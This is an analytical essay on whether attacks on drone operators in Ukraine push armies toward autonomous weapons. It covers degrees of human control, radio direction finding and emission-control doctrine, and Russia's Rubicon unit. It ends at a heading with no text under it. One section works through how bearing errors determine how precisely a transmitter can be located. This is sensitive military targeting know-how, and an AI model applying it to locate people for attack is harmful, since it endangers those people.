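# Attacks on drone operators and the pressure toward autonomous weapons

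## Remote control, human oversight and the argument to be tested

A remotely controlled weapon is one that a person steers or fires from a distance, over a connection that carries commands to the weapon and usually sends video back. The best-known examples are armed drones, uncrewed aircraft that either drop munitions or fly into the target and explode. Russia and Ukraine have both come to rely on them since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Matlack and Gill (2026), in *Teaching Humans in the Loop*, put Ukraine's domestic production for 2026 at seven million drones.

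A drone operator is safer than a pilot in a cockpit, but an enemy who finds the operator's location can attack it. One argument holds that this danger will lead armies to let software choose targets, whatever their rules on human oversight require. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human judgment out of targeting completely, including judgment about proportionate force and civilian safety, though she adds that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

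### How a remote attack drone works

FPV ("first-person view") drones do much of the fighting. They are small, cheap attack drones that a person flies through the drone's own camera. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes the six months he spent on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The usual model has four propellers, measures seven to twelve inches along each side, and carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The explosion destroys the drone along with whatever it hits, and a sortie uses up about $500 of materiel.

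An attack typically starts with a request from higher command. The team prepares a drone, and at this stage finds that about a quarter of them have a fault that prevents takeoff. It also has to find a free radio frequency, which can take half an hour when a dozen teams share a handful of channels. The controller, meaning the person who flies a remote weapon or approves its strikes, puts on goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera. These drones have no compass or satellite navigation, so a navigator follows the video and pictures from other reconnaissance assets, and talks the controller along the route. The control link, here a radio connection, carries the controller's commands to the drone and the video back over up to ten kilometres. Once the controller recognises the target, the drone dives into it. In the best conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request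 to strike.

By Jajcay's own count, only 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target. Enemy jamming, which disrupts a control link or navigation signal with interference, brought down 31 percent. Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the radio signal when a drone gets close to the ground. Controllers sometimes deal with this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it in after they lose control.

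The person flying a drone is not necessarily the one who decides to strike the target. Artillery has long-settled rules about who may order fire, but FPV drones fit them badly. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, treats the question of who can authorise an FPV drone strike as a gap in doctrine.

Drones can also be controlled through a fibre-optic cable that they unreel behind them, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Other drones use satellite internet. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, watched soldiers in southern Ukraine assemble and launch the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone whose controller can sit in a control room anywhere in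 the country. The controller can therefore be hundreds of kilometres from the rest of the drone crew, who launch, arm and maintain the drone near the front, and can face a very different level of danger.

### One truck, three degrees of control

The usual vocabulary for oversight sorts weapons by where a person stands in relation to a decision-making "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, gives definitions close to those still in use. An imagined case shows how the categories differ. A military supply truck is driving along a road eight kilometres behind the front.

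With a *human in the loop*, the weapon strikes only after a person approves that strike. The controller flies the drone along the road, sees the truck, hears from the navigator that it is the right one, and dives the drone at it. If the controller then sees a red cross on the truck's side, he or she pulls the drone away. If the link fails before anybody has approved the attack, the drone does not strike the truck.

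With a *human on the loop*, the drone patrols the road by itself. Its software matches a shape in the camera image to the category "military truck" and begins the attack, while the controller watches the video and can call it off. The truck now survives only if somebody acts, perhaps within a few seconds. A jammer still protects the truck if the designers have programmed the drone to break off when the link drops, but if they have programmed it to carry on, the controller can no longer supervise the attack or stop it.

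With a *human out of the loop*, the weapon selects and strikes targets after launch, and nobody can intervene. A commander gives *pre-launch authorisation* for a type of target, an area and a period, such as military trucks on a particular stretch of road for the next forty minutes. The drone flies without a control link and hits the first object its software classifies as a military truck, even if it is actually an ambulance. The people who launched it may already have left by then, which is why the danger to operators bears on the question of autonomy.

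Real weapons fit these categories less neatly. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" even with a person on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that it makes no practical difference. Its *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) points out that the US military's directive at the time used "autonomous weapon system" more broadly, for every weapon that selects its own targets, including those with an attentive supervisor. People who agree about what an army's weapons do can therefore still disagree about whether those weapons are autonomous.

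DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, has the deeper complaint that whether a person is in the loop depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, but on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. In the case of the truck, the commander who chose the road and the hour was in the loop if it covers the whole mission, but nobody was if it covers only the final dive. DiNapoli would replace the terms with "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much human judgment and power to intervene a use of force requires. The complaint is fair, but the three terms remain usable if they always refer to the decision to strike a particular object.

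### Flying and choosing

Software can fly a drone without choosing what it hits. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers autonomy for mobility and for targeting under separate headings.

*Terminal guidance* automates part of the flying. The controller picks out a truck on the screen from, say, a kilometre away and locks onto it, and software steers the last part of the flight whether or not the link holds. There is a human in the loop because a person chose the truck, but nobody can reverse that choice once the link is lost. (The same is true of a drone that coasts in on momentum, with no software involved.) With *autonomous target selection*, the weapon itself selects which object to strike, within limits that somebody set before launch.

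Much of the military benefit of autonomy comes from navigation. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. The Washington think tank's study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drones with autonomous navigation depend less on a steady link and a skilled pilot. Software that recognises targets can lock on from an average of one kilometre in combat, but neither this software nor autonomous navigation requires people to give up the choice of target.

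Weapons that find their own targets are not new either. SIPRI dates the technology to the 1970s, and in 2017 it found that performance dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. These weapons are still uncommon in Ukraine, where most systems keep a person in or on the loop and use autonomy for tasks such as terminal guidance and flying through jamming, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. However, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that the drone, which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, had picked its final target itself.

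### The argument

The idea that remote control is a passing stage is older than the present war. In 2018 the journalist Kelsey Atherton argued in the defence publication C4ISRNET that remotely piloted aircraft were "an anomaly of open skies". American drones could work as they did because nobody was shooting at them or interfering with their signals. Without clear airwaves, the aircraft would have to operate with minimal human control. The argument rested partly on bandwidth. A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander, about the speed of a 1990s modem. That is enough for a low-resolution snapshot every other second but far too little for flying by video, so the pilot becomes a supervisor.

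Atherton's argument rests on jamming and bandwidth, so it would hold even if no enemy ever attacked a controller. A separate argument starts from the controller's safety. Human Rights Watch had already touched on it in 2012, when it listed lower risk to a military's own soldiers among the attractions of autonomous weapons, along with savings in manpower and faster reactions. In Ukraine this argument has become close to policy. The Cipher Brief quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying that the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield" (UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is the military term for a drone). The near-term aim was to let controllers work from anywhere in Ukraine, and the ultimate aim was full autonomy.

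Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Remote control leaves a person whom the enemy can find.
2. Killing that person is worth more to the enemy than destroying the drone.
3. Giving functions to the machine reduces the person's exposure.
4. Protections that keep the decision human do not reduce the exposure as well at a bearable cost.
5. Armies at war choose what keeps their people alive and hits targets, and their enemies follow.

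Conclusion: rules that require human oversight give way.

Each step could be false. The first step would be weakened if controllers could routinely work where the enemy can neither locate nor reach them. The Zozulia's controller may already work in such a place, but the soldiers who start its engine do not, so this step needs checking separately for the controller and the rest of the crew.

The available figures tentatively support premise 2, on the relative value of the person. An FPV sortie costs about $500, while a highly proficient controller can take months to train, according to Jajcay, and Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that up to 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Evidence that armies replace lost crews easily, or do not go out of their way to hunt enemy crews, would count against the premise, though the losses of drone operators that The Cipher Brief links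 to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, suggest that they do hunt them. However, CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in anything from 30 minutes to a day. If so, automation makes the controller easier to replace, and the enemy gains less by killing one.

Premise 3 fails if crews with more autonomous drones still have to go just as near the front and stay there just as long. Somebody still has to carry, arm and launch the drones. If most of the added safety comes from software that flies the drone, armies can have that safety and still leave the choice of target to a person. Autonomy puts pressure on human oversight only if crews are in even less danger when the drone also chooses the target.

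Cables, satellite links and greater distance are the obvious alternatives to autonomy, and premise 4 is false if they protect people about as well at a price armies will pay. The National Guard's shift to fibre-optic drones shows that a force under fire will sometimes keep its human pilots and change the control link instead. But Jajcay reported in 2025 that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, that the cable snags, and that several controllers he spoke to resisted using it.

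Premise 5 would be weaker if one side adopted autonomous weapons and the other did not follow, or if armies turned down autonomous weapons that worked, whether for legal or political reasons or because commanders did not trust them to hit the right targets. Separately, the movement toward autonomy may have other causes. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones because the country is short of soldiers. If such shortages, or the jamming that Atherton wrote about, explain most of the movement, oversight rules may well weaken, but attacks on controllers will not be the main reason.

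Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion follows only for some rules. A rule that a person must approve every strike conflicts with using a drone that has no control link. But an army could withdraw its controllers and still obey a rule that accepts authorisation before launch.

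## How transmissions give controllers away, and the doctrine of radio silence

A controller who flies a drone by radio has to transmit throughout the flight, and an enemy with the right receivers can trace the signal to its source. The argument's first premise, that remote control leaves a person whom the enemy can find, depends mainly on this fact. Armies and navies knew it long before they had drones, and they responded by limiting transmissions or stopping them altogether. That practice makes it harder to follow any rule that a person must approve each strike.

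### Why the enemy can hear the link

A simple antenna radiates in all directions. The drone's receiver catches a minute share of the energy, and the rest travels on to whoever else has a receiver. In open air the power that arrives falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far from the controller as the drone gets a quarter as much. Distance protects the operator less than this suggests, because someone looking for the controller only has to notice the signal and measure its direction, while the drone has to decode every command. The drone's antenna is also small and light, whereas a vehicle has room for one that gathers four times as much energy, which makes up for the doubled distance.

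Drone controllers have more trouble hiding their signals than most radio users do. A company commander reporting to headquarters transmits toward the rear and can put a hill between the antenna and the enemy, but a controller's signal has to reach a drone flying over the enemy. Narrow beams therefore help controllers less. According to the US Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), the main beam of a directional antenna is much harder to detect because the enemy would have to be directly in its path. When a drone attacks, that path runs toward the enemy's positions.

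A ridge may block a controller's signal from reaching a receiver on low ground behind it, even when the drone, a hundred metres up, has a clear line to the controller's antenna. But the enemy can also put receivers on masts and aircraft.

Encryption does not hide a transmitter's location. In *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable*, an essay for American artillery soldiers, Bartlett points out that an enemy can locate a headquarters without reading its messages. Many military radios also jump rapidly between frequencies, which makes them harder to jam, but the US Army still considers units that use this technique vulnerable to direction finding.

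A drone's command signal can be traced back to the controller's side, while its video signal leads to the drone. Even the command signal leads only to an antenna, which need not be where the controller is. McGovern (2025), in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, advises command posts to set their antennas more than a kilometre away if they can. An enemy who locates a transmitter exactly may therefore destroy only a mast and some cable.

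### From a bearing to a place on the map

*Direction finding* means locating a transmitter by measuring the direction its signal comes from. One receiver with a suitable antenna gives a *line of bearing*, which shows the transmitter's direction but not its distance. A receiver at another spot gives a second line, and the transmitter should be near the point where the two cross. The US Army calls this crossing a *cut*, and uses *fix* for a location based on three or more bearings. A single receiver can take all the bearings if it moves between measurements and the transmitter keeps sending.

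Every bearing has some error. If a receiver is 10 kilometres from a controller's antenna and its bearing is off by one degree, the bearing line misses the antenna by 10,000 m × tan 1°, or about 175 metres. If a second, exact bearing crosses the first at a right angle, the estimated position is also off by about 175 metres. If the lines cross at only 20 degrees, they are nearly parallel, so a small sideways shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. The error grows by a factor of 1/sin 20°, or about 2.9, to roughly 510 metres.

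The angle depends on how far apart the receivers are. In the table below, both receivers are 10 kilometres from the antenna, and the last column allows for an error of up to one degree either way in each bearing.

| Angle between the bearings | Distance between the receivers | Error if one bearing is 1° off | Area left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 14.1 km | 175 m | 12 hectares |
| 53° | 8.9 km | 220 m | 15 hectares |
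| 20° | 3.5 km | 510 m | 36 hectares |

The 53-degree case matches the US Army's rule of thumb for its direction-finding teams, which is that a network works well out to a depth equal to the distance between its two outermost sites. For a target at that depth, opposite the middle of the line, the geometry increases the error by only a quarter. Beyond that depth, the bearings soon become too close to parallel.

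A third bearing rarely passes through the point where the first two cross, so the three lines enclose a small triangle. The analyst draws a circle around it, assumes the transmitter is somewhere inside, and can shrink the circle by taking more bearings.

Real errors may be larger than one degree, which is a convenient figure for arithmetic. Radio waves bend when they cross a coastline at an angle, and they bounce off buildings and hillsides. Trucks and barbed wire close to the receiver can pick up a signal and radiate it again. The ground around the transmitter also distorts the signal, and the US Army regards this error as usually small only when the receiver is more than 15 kilometres away. Much of the FPV drone fighting takes place at shorter range.

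Twelve hectares is about 17 football pitches. That is too imprecise a location for reliably shelling a particular dugout, but a camera drone can search the area in minutes. McGovern, drawing on a 2023 New York Times investigation, reports that direction finding enabled Russian forces to identify Ukrainian drone control stations and target them with artillery. Russia also has units that specialise in this kind of radio reconnaissance.

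How quickly a transmission leads to an attack is less certain. Bartlett opens his essay with a scenario in which the enemy detects a headquarters' emissions at 0221, locates their source at 0224, and has drones and artillery fire on the way by 0228. He names no unit, date or source, so the seven minutes are best taken as an illustration. An FPV drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour needs ten minutes to cover ten kilometres, so on Bartlett's timetable its controller would come under attack before it arrived. Attacks that fast cannot be routine at the front, because teams like Jajcay's have lasted for months while flying by radio.

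### What else reveals a crew

Radio is only one way to find a drone crew. Drones are noisy at takeoff, and the larger ones need open ground and several people to prepare them. The vehicles that bring batteries and explosives leave tracks, and their engines stay warm after they stop. Antennas work badly behind trees or earth, so crews must place them where a camera overhead may see them. A bomber drone returning to reload can lead an enemy observer to its landing site. If the video is unencrypted, as it is on many cheap drones, anyone who intercepts it at takeoff can see the launch site.

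Phones add to the problem. According to Army Times' *Hiding in plain sight*, the US military discovered in 2018 that service members' fitness apps were producing a heat map of their locations. McGovern notes, however, that civilian mobile traffic near a city can mask military signals on similar frequencies, as happened when Russian troops approached Kyiv.

Radio bearings narrow the search from a long front to a few fields, and a camera then finds the van or the antenna. McGovern therefore warns that controlling emissions is not enough without camouflage and limits on noise and light.

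Most of the visible signs would remain if the drone flew itself, since a crew would still have to launch it. So the first premise holds for a controller who works by radio near the front and, to some extent, for the crew of a fully autonomous drone. Without a control link, the enemy has one fewer clue, although it is the one they can detect from farthest away without already knowing where to look.

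### Keeping quiet at sea

Radio silence developed in navies. A ship beyond the horizon can't be seen, and for most of the last century an enemy was most likely to find it through its own transmissions. During the First World War, British coastal stations took bearings on German warships' radio signals. In May 1916, shortly before the Battle of Jutland, they noticed that the bearing of one ship's signals had shifted by about a degree and a half, one of the signs that the German fleet was leaving harbour.

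The Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 crossed the northern Pacific without transmitting. They could still receive, and the order to go ahead reached them at sea by broadcast from Japan. A force can listen without giving away its position, so its commander can still send it orders, though he hears nothing back.

German submarines in the Atlantic worked in the opposite way. Admiral Karl Dönitz directed them from a headquarters ashore and wanted several to gather before they attacked a convoy, so the submarine that found the convoy had to report it and keep reporting. Its messages were short, but direction finders on Allied escort ships could still take a bearing on them, and an escort would then steam along the bearing toward the submarine. Central control let Dönitz concentrate his attacks, but it also gave his enemies a steady supply of bearings. A drone controller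 has the same problem as the submarine captain, because flying a drone requires sending it commands.

### What American doctrine asks for

The modern term is *emission control*, meaning military rules on when and how a force may transmit, intended to keep it from being found. Under the American definition, which covers sound as well as radio, commanders are supposed to get the most out of their communications while making themselves hard to detect, two aims that are in tension. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020) lists emission control as a form of "electromagnetic protection", alongside measures such as shielding equipment and making aircraft stealthy. Joint commanders are also responsible for managing their force's *signature*, which is everything about it that an enemy can detect.

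In its 2023 manual, the US Army considers the enemy's ability to locate and target friendly communications the greatest threat to command at the tactical level. It sets five levels of emission control, and each unit is supposed to list all its transmitters and decide what each may do at each level. Commanders should treat the middle level as normal during operations. Many of the techniques are ordinary good practice, such as using no more power than necessary and thinking out a message before sending it.

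Field Manual 3-0, the Army's main operations manual, gives leaders a general duty to apply emission control, "balancing the risks to the force with the risks to the mission." This wording is from the October 2022 edition, as quoted in *Tactical EMCON Risks*, a page by CRFS, a company that sells monitoring equipment.

All this is partly a rediscovery. The foreword to FM 3-12, the US Army's 2021 manual on cyberspace and electromagnetic warfare, says the Army spent two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan fighting enemies who could not challenge its technology. The Army warns there that other powers now threaten its dominance of the spectrum. A generation of American officers could transmit freely, and most of what the public knows about remotely piloted aircraft dates from those years.

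The Marine Corps addresses the problem as part of managing all of a force's signatures, which it divides into physical, technical and administrative ones. It announced a planning handbook in *Publication and Availability of the Signature Management Planning Handbook* (2021) and a companion on assessing one's own force in *Publication and Availability of the Signature Management, Own Force Signature Assessment Handbook* (2022). Signature management matters particularly to the Marines because they plan to place small bases within reach of an enemy fleet to deny it the surrounding sea. AFCEA's *Disruptive by Design* identifies signature management as the critical vulnerability of that plan. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Signature Management* (2019) treats an electronic footprint as the responsibility of everybody in government service, specialists or not.

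None of these rules simply orders troops to be silent. McGovern, an Army captain who has commanded a cavalry troop, explains that at the stricter levels leaders are less able to steer a manoeuvre or coordinate a change of plan. Restricting the system that shows vehicles where friendly units are also makes friendly fire more likely. He thinks tight restrictions suit defence and logistics, where units stay put and few decisions are urgent. He judges that in a combined attack by tanks, infantry and artillery, reliable communication probably outweighs the danger from enemy electronic warfare. An officer who applied his reasoning to drones could well decide that a valuable target justified transmitting.

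American practice also lags behind the manuals. In April 2025 McGovern found that many American armoured and cavalry units had not yet written procedures for emission control, and that the Army's publicly available doctrine offered few examples to copy. Bartlett complains that soldiers learn to operate radios without learning to think about what their transmissions reveal. He wants instructors to time every transmission in training and to remove from the exercise any platoon that talks for too long. If emission control is pushing the US Army away from remote control, the change has so far been mostly in its manuals.

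Measurements would help settle how strong the push ought to be. The National Training Center in California can produce "heatmaps" of a visiting unit's emissions, and McGovern wants the Army to pool such data from its training centres and compare it with intelligence on Russian equipment. He mentions one relevant trial, a 2019 exercise at Twentynine Palms in which the 2nd Marine Division practised moving under strict emission control. The units learned how much harder command becomes under those conditions, but he gives no figure for how much the restrictions reduced their chance of being found.

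### The moment of approval

Most advice on emission control assumes that people are sending messages, which can be kept brief, held until an agreed time, or carried by hand. A controller flying a drone by video can do none of this, because they have to correct its course continuously. Bartlett calls a five-minute situation report "exposure", and a ten-kilometre drone flight lasts twice as long.

Radio silence conflicts less with human control when software flies the drone. In the example of the truck on the road, a drone that navigates by itself can search the road without any commands. When it finds something, it sends back a picture, and the controller answers with a single short signal that permits the attack. The controller still approves the attack but transmits for perhaps a second instead of ten minutes. Emission control is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid manual flying than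 to remove human approval.

Even a one-second transmission can expose the controller. A unit that reports at agreed times can first move somewhere safer or wait until the enemy is busy elsewhere, but an approval has to be sent while the truck is in view. The link must also work in both directions at that moment, when the drone is close to the enemy and possibly to the enemy's jammers. Under complete radio silence, the controller cannot approve anything.

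With a person on the loop, the controller watches and transmits only to stop an attack, so an uneventful mission requires no transmission from the ground. But the drone will attack unless it receives an order to stop, and its software cannot distinguish a controller who approves of the target from one whose order never arrived. Having the drone break off when the link drops would restore the safeguard, but this requires a regular signal to confirm that the link is working, and the enemy can detect that signal too.

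### Orders given in advance

Commanders have long faced this problem with people, and have dealt with it by settling as much as possible beforehand. Under *mission command*, as Americans call it, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and leave the method to them, so that subordinates can carry on when they cannot talk to headquarters. Armies also value this for other reasons, above all speed. McGovern recommends such orders for working under tight emission control, and Bartlett calls mission command "a survivability requirement."

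In 1988, during a NATO exercise in Germany, the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division moved two combat brigades and their support more than 150 kilometres under radio listening silence, in which units receive but do not transmit. The move took 42 hours and used 4,534 vehicles on three routes. Preparation made up for the lack of radio contact. The division had held an exercise beforehand so that everyone understood the plan, and military police and staff officers waited at the refuelling and maintenance stops to sort out problems and pass on the few necessary reports. The move was impressive, but silence was easier to keep because the division was only travelling and nobody had to decide whether to kill anyone.

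Submarines are a closer parallel. A submerged boat can receive very-low-frequency radio, which the US Army lists as a band for submarine communications, without having to reply. In the Pacific during the Second World War, American submarine captains had orders that assigned them an area to patrol and, from the first day, allowed them to attack Japanese shipping without warning. These orders resembled pre-launch authorisation for a drone, except that the captain then chose each ship to attack, usually without asking anyone.

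The arrangement could fail badly, even when an experienced officer applied the limits set in advance. On 1 April 1945 the USS Queenfish sank the Awa Maru, killing some 2,000 people. The United States had promised the Japanese ship safe passage because it had carried relief supplies for prisoners of war, and headquarters had broadcast the exception to its submarines. The Queenfish's captain, Charles Loughlin, fired by radar in fog, believing he was attacking a warship. A court martial convicted him of negligence in obeying orders and sentenced him to a letter of admonition. The navy could at least question him about what he knew and what he had taken the ship to be.

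British missile submarines are an extreme case of the practice. Each carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister makes that decision in advance, but an officer at sea must still judge whether such an attack has happened.

### Whether a machine can take such orders

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett proposes giving drones the same kind of instructions. He is concerned with jamming rather than the danger to controllers, but radio silence would also cut a drone off from its controller. Soldiers who lose contact already rely on what the Army calls *commander's intent*, which includes "key tasks", the significant things a force must do to reach the desired result. Corbett would translate these tasks into instructions that a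 drone can follow once its link fails.

In his example, a ground unit launches several reconnaissance drones to look for enemy equipment, and jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. Each drone then carries out its stored tasks. Navigating without satellites, it visits a sequence of areas where the unit expects targets, and its software compares the camera images with a ranked list of equipment. If something matches, the drone works out the coordinates. It then flies back toward where it lost the link, and on toward its operator, until it can report. People decide what to do with the report, and the drone gets a new task.

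This lets the drone search in silence while a human still decides whether to strike, but it delays the attack. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about eight kilometres in ten minutes and will be gone by the time anybody approves a strike, whereas an artillery position or a supply dump may well still be there. A force can therefore combine long periods of radio silence with human approval of each attack when its targets stay put. When targets move, it is tempted to let the drone strike at once. Corbett acknowledges that lethal force without explicit human approval remains contested, not least because the drone could misidentify targets where civilians live.

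Corbett also concedes that some key tasks are hard to turn into discrete instructions for a machine. He picks key tasks because they are the most concrete part of a commander's intent, but this leaves out much of what makes intent useful to people. A lieutenant who knows that the aim is to stop supplies reaching a bridge will leave the trucks alone once the bridge has fallen, and will hesitate if the trucks turn out to be full of prisoners. Research that Corbett cites suggests that software may be able to extract tasks from a written order, but a commander also needs good grounds to expect that the drone will apply the order's purpose to a scene that nobody described in advance.

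For people, those grounds come from training together and watching how a particular officer behaves under pressure. Machines have to be tested instead, which can be more systematic but covers only the situations the testers thought of. A fault in target-recognition software is also present in every drone that carries the same version, whereas Loughlin misjudged one ship on one night.

A captain who doubts his orders can also break radio silence and ask, accepting the risk to his boat. Engineers can give a drone a similar option by programming it to abandon the attack when its confidence falls below a set level, or to fly back and report, as in Corbett's example. Neither measure helps when the software is wrong but confident, so a drone that confidently mistakes an ambulance for a target would still attack it.

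The comparison with drones is weakest on responsibility. When Loughlin sank the wrong ship, he had made his own choice within his orders, and he answered for it. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle cannot stand trial, so any blame has to go to people who acted earlier, such as the officer who set the target type, area and period, or those who tested the software and approved its use. They may have been careful and still not have known that the vehicle would be on the road.

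The comparison with silent forces therefore supports advance orders to machines only within narrow limits. If scouts have confirmed that only military traffic is using a stretch of road, an order to strike trucks there for the next forty minutes requires little judgment from the drone. The officer who gives it can reasonably take responsibility for the result, much as a gunner does for shells that can't be called back. As the area widens or the period lengthens, the result depends more on things the officer could not have known at launch, and the drone has to make more of the decisions that mission command leaves to a trusted subordinate.

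## Drone crews as priority targets in Ukraine

The argument's second premise is that killing a drone's operator is worth more to the enemy than destroying the drone. Searching for a crew's dugout and hitting it takes time, drones and sometimes an expensive rocket, and the enemy could put the same effort into shooting down drones or attacking infantry. Both armies in Ukraine behave as though the premise is true, but it is much harder to establish how many crews they have killed.

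### What a crew is worth

An FPV drone makes one attack. By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of sorties hit their target, so shooting down one drone prevents less than half a hit on average, and the crew launches another. According to the office of the President of Ukraine, a strike crew under Junior Lieutenant Andrii Mykhno hit more than 800 targets between July 2024 and March 2025, or about three a day. Mykhno, who has since died in the war, was a decorated commander, and most crews presumably hit far fewer. If an ordinary crew hits a tenth as many targets, and a month passes before a replacement crew is equally good, killing the first crew prevents about nine hits, roughly as many as shooting down 20 drones.

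The calculation depends heavily on that month. The enemy would gain little from hitting a crew if a trained replacement could take over the next morning, but neither side seems to have many crews to spare. A Ukrainian rapper turned drone operator, quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), says drones are easy to replace but pilots are not. Another Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that the Russian unit opposite could change teams every five hours, while his own side had too few people to rotate and still needed to sleep. Russia has shortages too. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, cites a Ukrainian brigade's observation that Russians near Kharkiv still flew mostly radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators.

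Automation could shorten the gap, since CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in a day or less. But a day's training won't cover everything an experienced crew knows, such as where to put an antenna, how to handle explosives in the dark and when to leave a position.

Robert Brovdi, who commands the separate drone branch of Ukraine's military, rates his personnel even more highly. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reports his claim that drone units make up 2 percent of Ukraine's personnel and cause a third of enemy casualties. That would make each member about 17 times as deadly as the average soldier. Brovdi is speaking for his own branch, and the comparison overstates its contribution, because drone crews can work only while infantry hold the ground in front of them.

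That infantry is now thin. In ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, a podcast episode with the military analyst Rob Lee, the hosts describe a front where a forward line of drone teams has replaced the forward line of troops. An advancing army has to deal with those teams first. According to the war newsletter Trench Art, Russia once used artillery to suppress enemy artillery so that its armour could move, but it now directs precision bombs, small cruise missiles and drones at Ukrainian drone teams. No army would fire a cruise missile to stop a single $500 drone, so this choice of weapons is good evidence that Russia treats the crews as priority targets.

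### Rubicon

Russian forces have tried to attack Ukrainian drone operators since the beginning of the war, according to *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses* (Lister and Gak, 2025), a CNN report. On 2 August 2024 Russia's new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered the creation of the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, the unit that came to specialise in these attacks. Until then, much of Russia's drone effort had depended on volunteers and donations, and good ideas had spread unevenly through the army.

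According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), the centre develops drones, trains instructors, works out tactics for the rest of the military and sends its own detachments into combat. It pays about as well as Russia's special operations forces, gets equipment directly from manufacturers, and may take whole drone teams from ordinary brigades. Its detachments typically target Ukrainian drone teams and supply lines, farther behind the front than other Russian units reach.

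Rubicon had its first notable success in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. Parts of three detachments attacked the roads supplying the Ukrainian-held area around Sudzha, partly with fibre-optic drones, and Ukraine pulled out in March 2025. In April most of those teams moved to the Donetsk region. *Impressions from the field research trip to Ukraine* (2025), by the Polish consultancy Rochan Consulting, reports that Russian drones mainly attacked troops close to the front line until mid-2025, when Rubicon changed the pattern.

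Russia had other units like Rubicon. In the Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling*, a deputy commander with the call sign Komers says that two of them, Judgement Day and Judgement Night, arrived opposite his regiment in Donetsk in spring 2025, and that Russian drone tactics changed completely within two or three days. Judgement Day began as a volunteer group, and Russia's defence ministry has since brought both units into its own system.

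The Foreign Policy Research Institute's figures show how fast Rubicon has grown:

| | Early 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Rubicon | about 1,450 | about 5,000 |
| Authorised posts | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| Posts in a standard detachment | 149 | 474 |
| Detachments | 8 | 17 |

A detachment of 474 has 106 posts for quadcopter FPV drones and 72 for fixed-wing ones, along with teams for reconnaissance aircraft and Lancets, a longer-range attack drone. Its counter-drone group has only 29 posts, 6 percent of the total, with two radar teams, two jamming teams and two radio-reconnaissance teams, which search for transmissions. The group is dangerous because the same detachment has dozens of crews who can attack what it finds. The institute credits Rubicon with shortening the time between locating a target and striking it.

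The growth has caused problems. Rubicon has lowered its standards to fill posts, and by spring 2026 it had still filled little more than half of those authorised. Every team it takes from an ordinary brigade leaves that brigade weaker. About 600 people followed Rubicon's first commander when he moved to a rival formation, the 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade. A defector named Simonov told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, that his superiors sent him to Rubicon in place of more experienced operators, and that he stayed on in a support role after failing his final exams. His story deserves some caution because of his defection and the outlet's government ties, but it fits the institute's analysis.

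Rubicon has not produced a breakthrough. Several of its detachments supported the Russian offensive around Pokrovsk in the second half of 2025. Russian troops took most of the city and of neighbouring Myrnohrad, but they failed to exploit a deep infiltration near Dobropillia after Ukraine rushed in assault troops and its own drone units. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russian advances largely stalled in 2026. "I wouldn't demonize this unit," Ukrainian drone officer Dmytro Batinov said of Rubicon's teams near Kharkiv, in remarks carried by the local outlet Gwara Media. He added that the unit was fairly small and that Ukrainian forces were targeting its pilots.

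### Ukraine's bounty on drone crews

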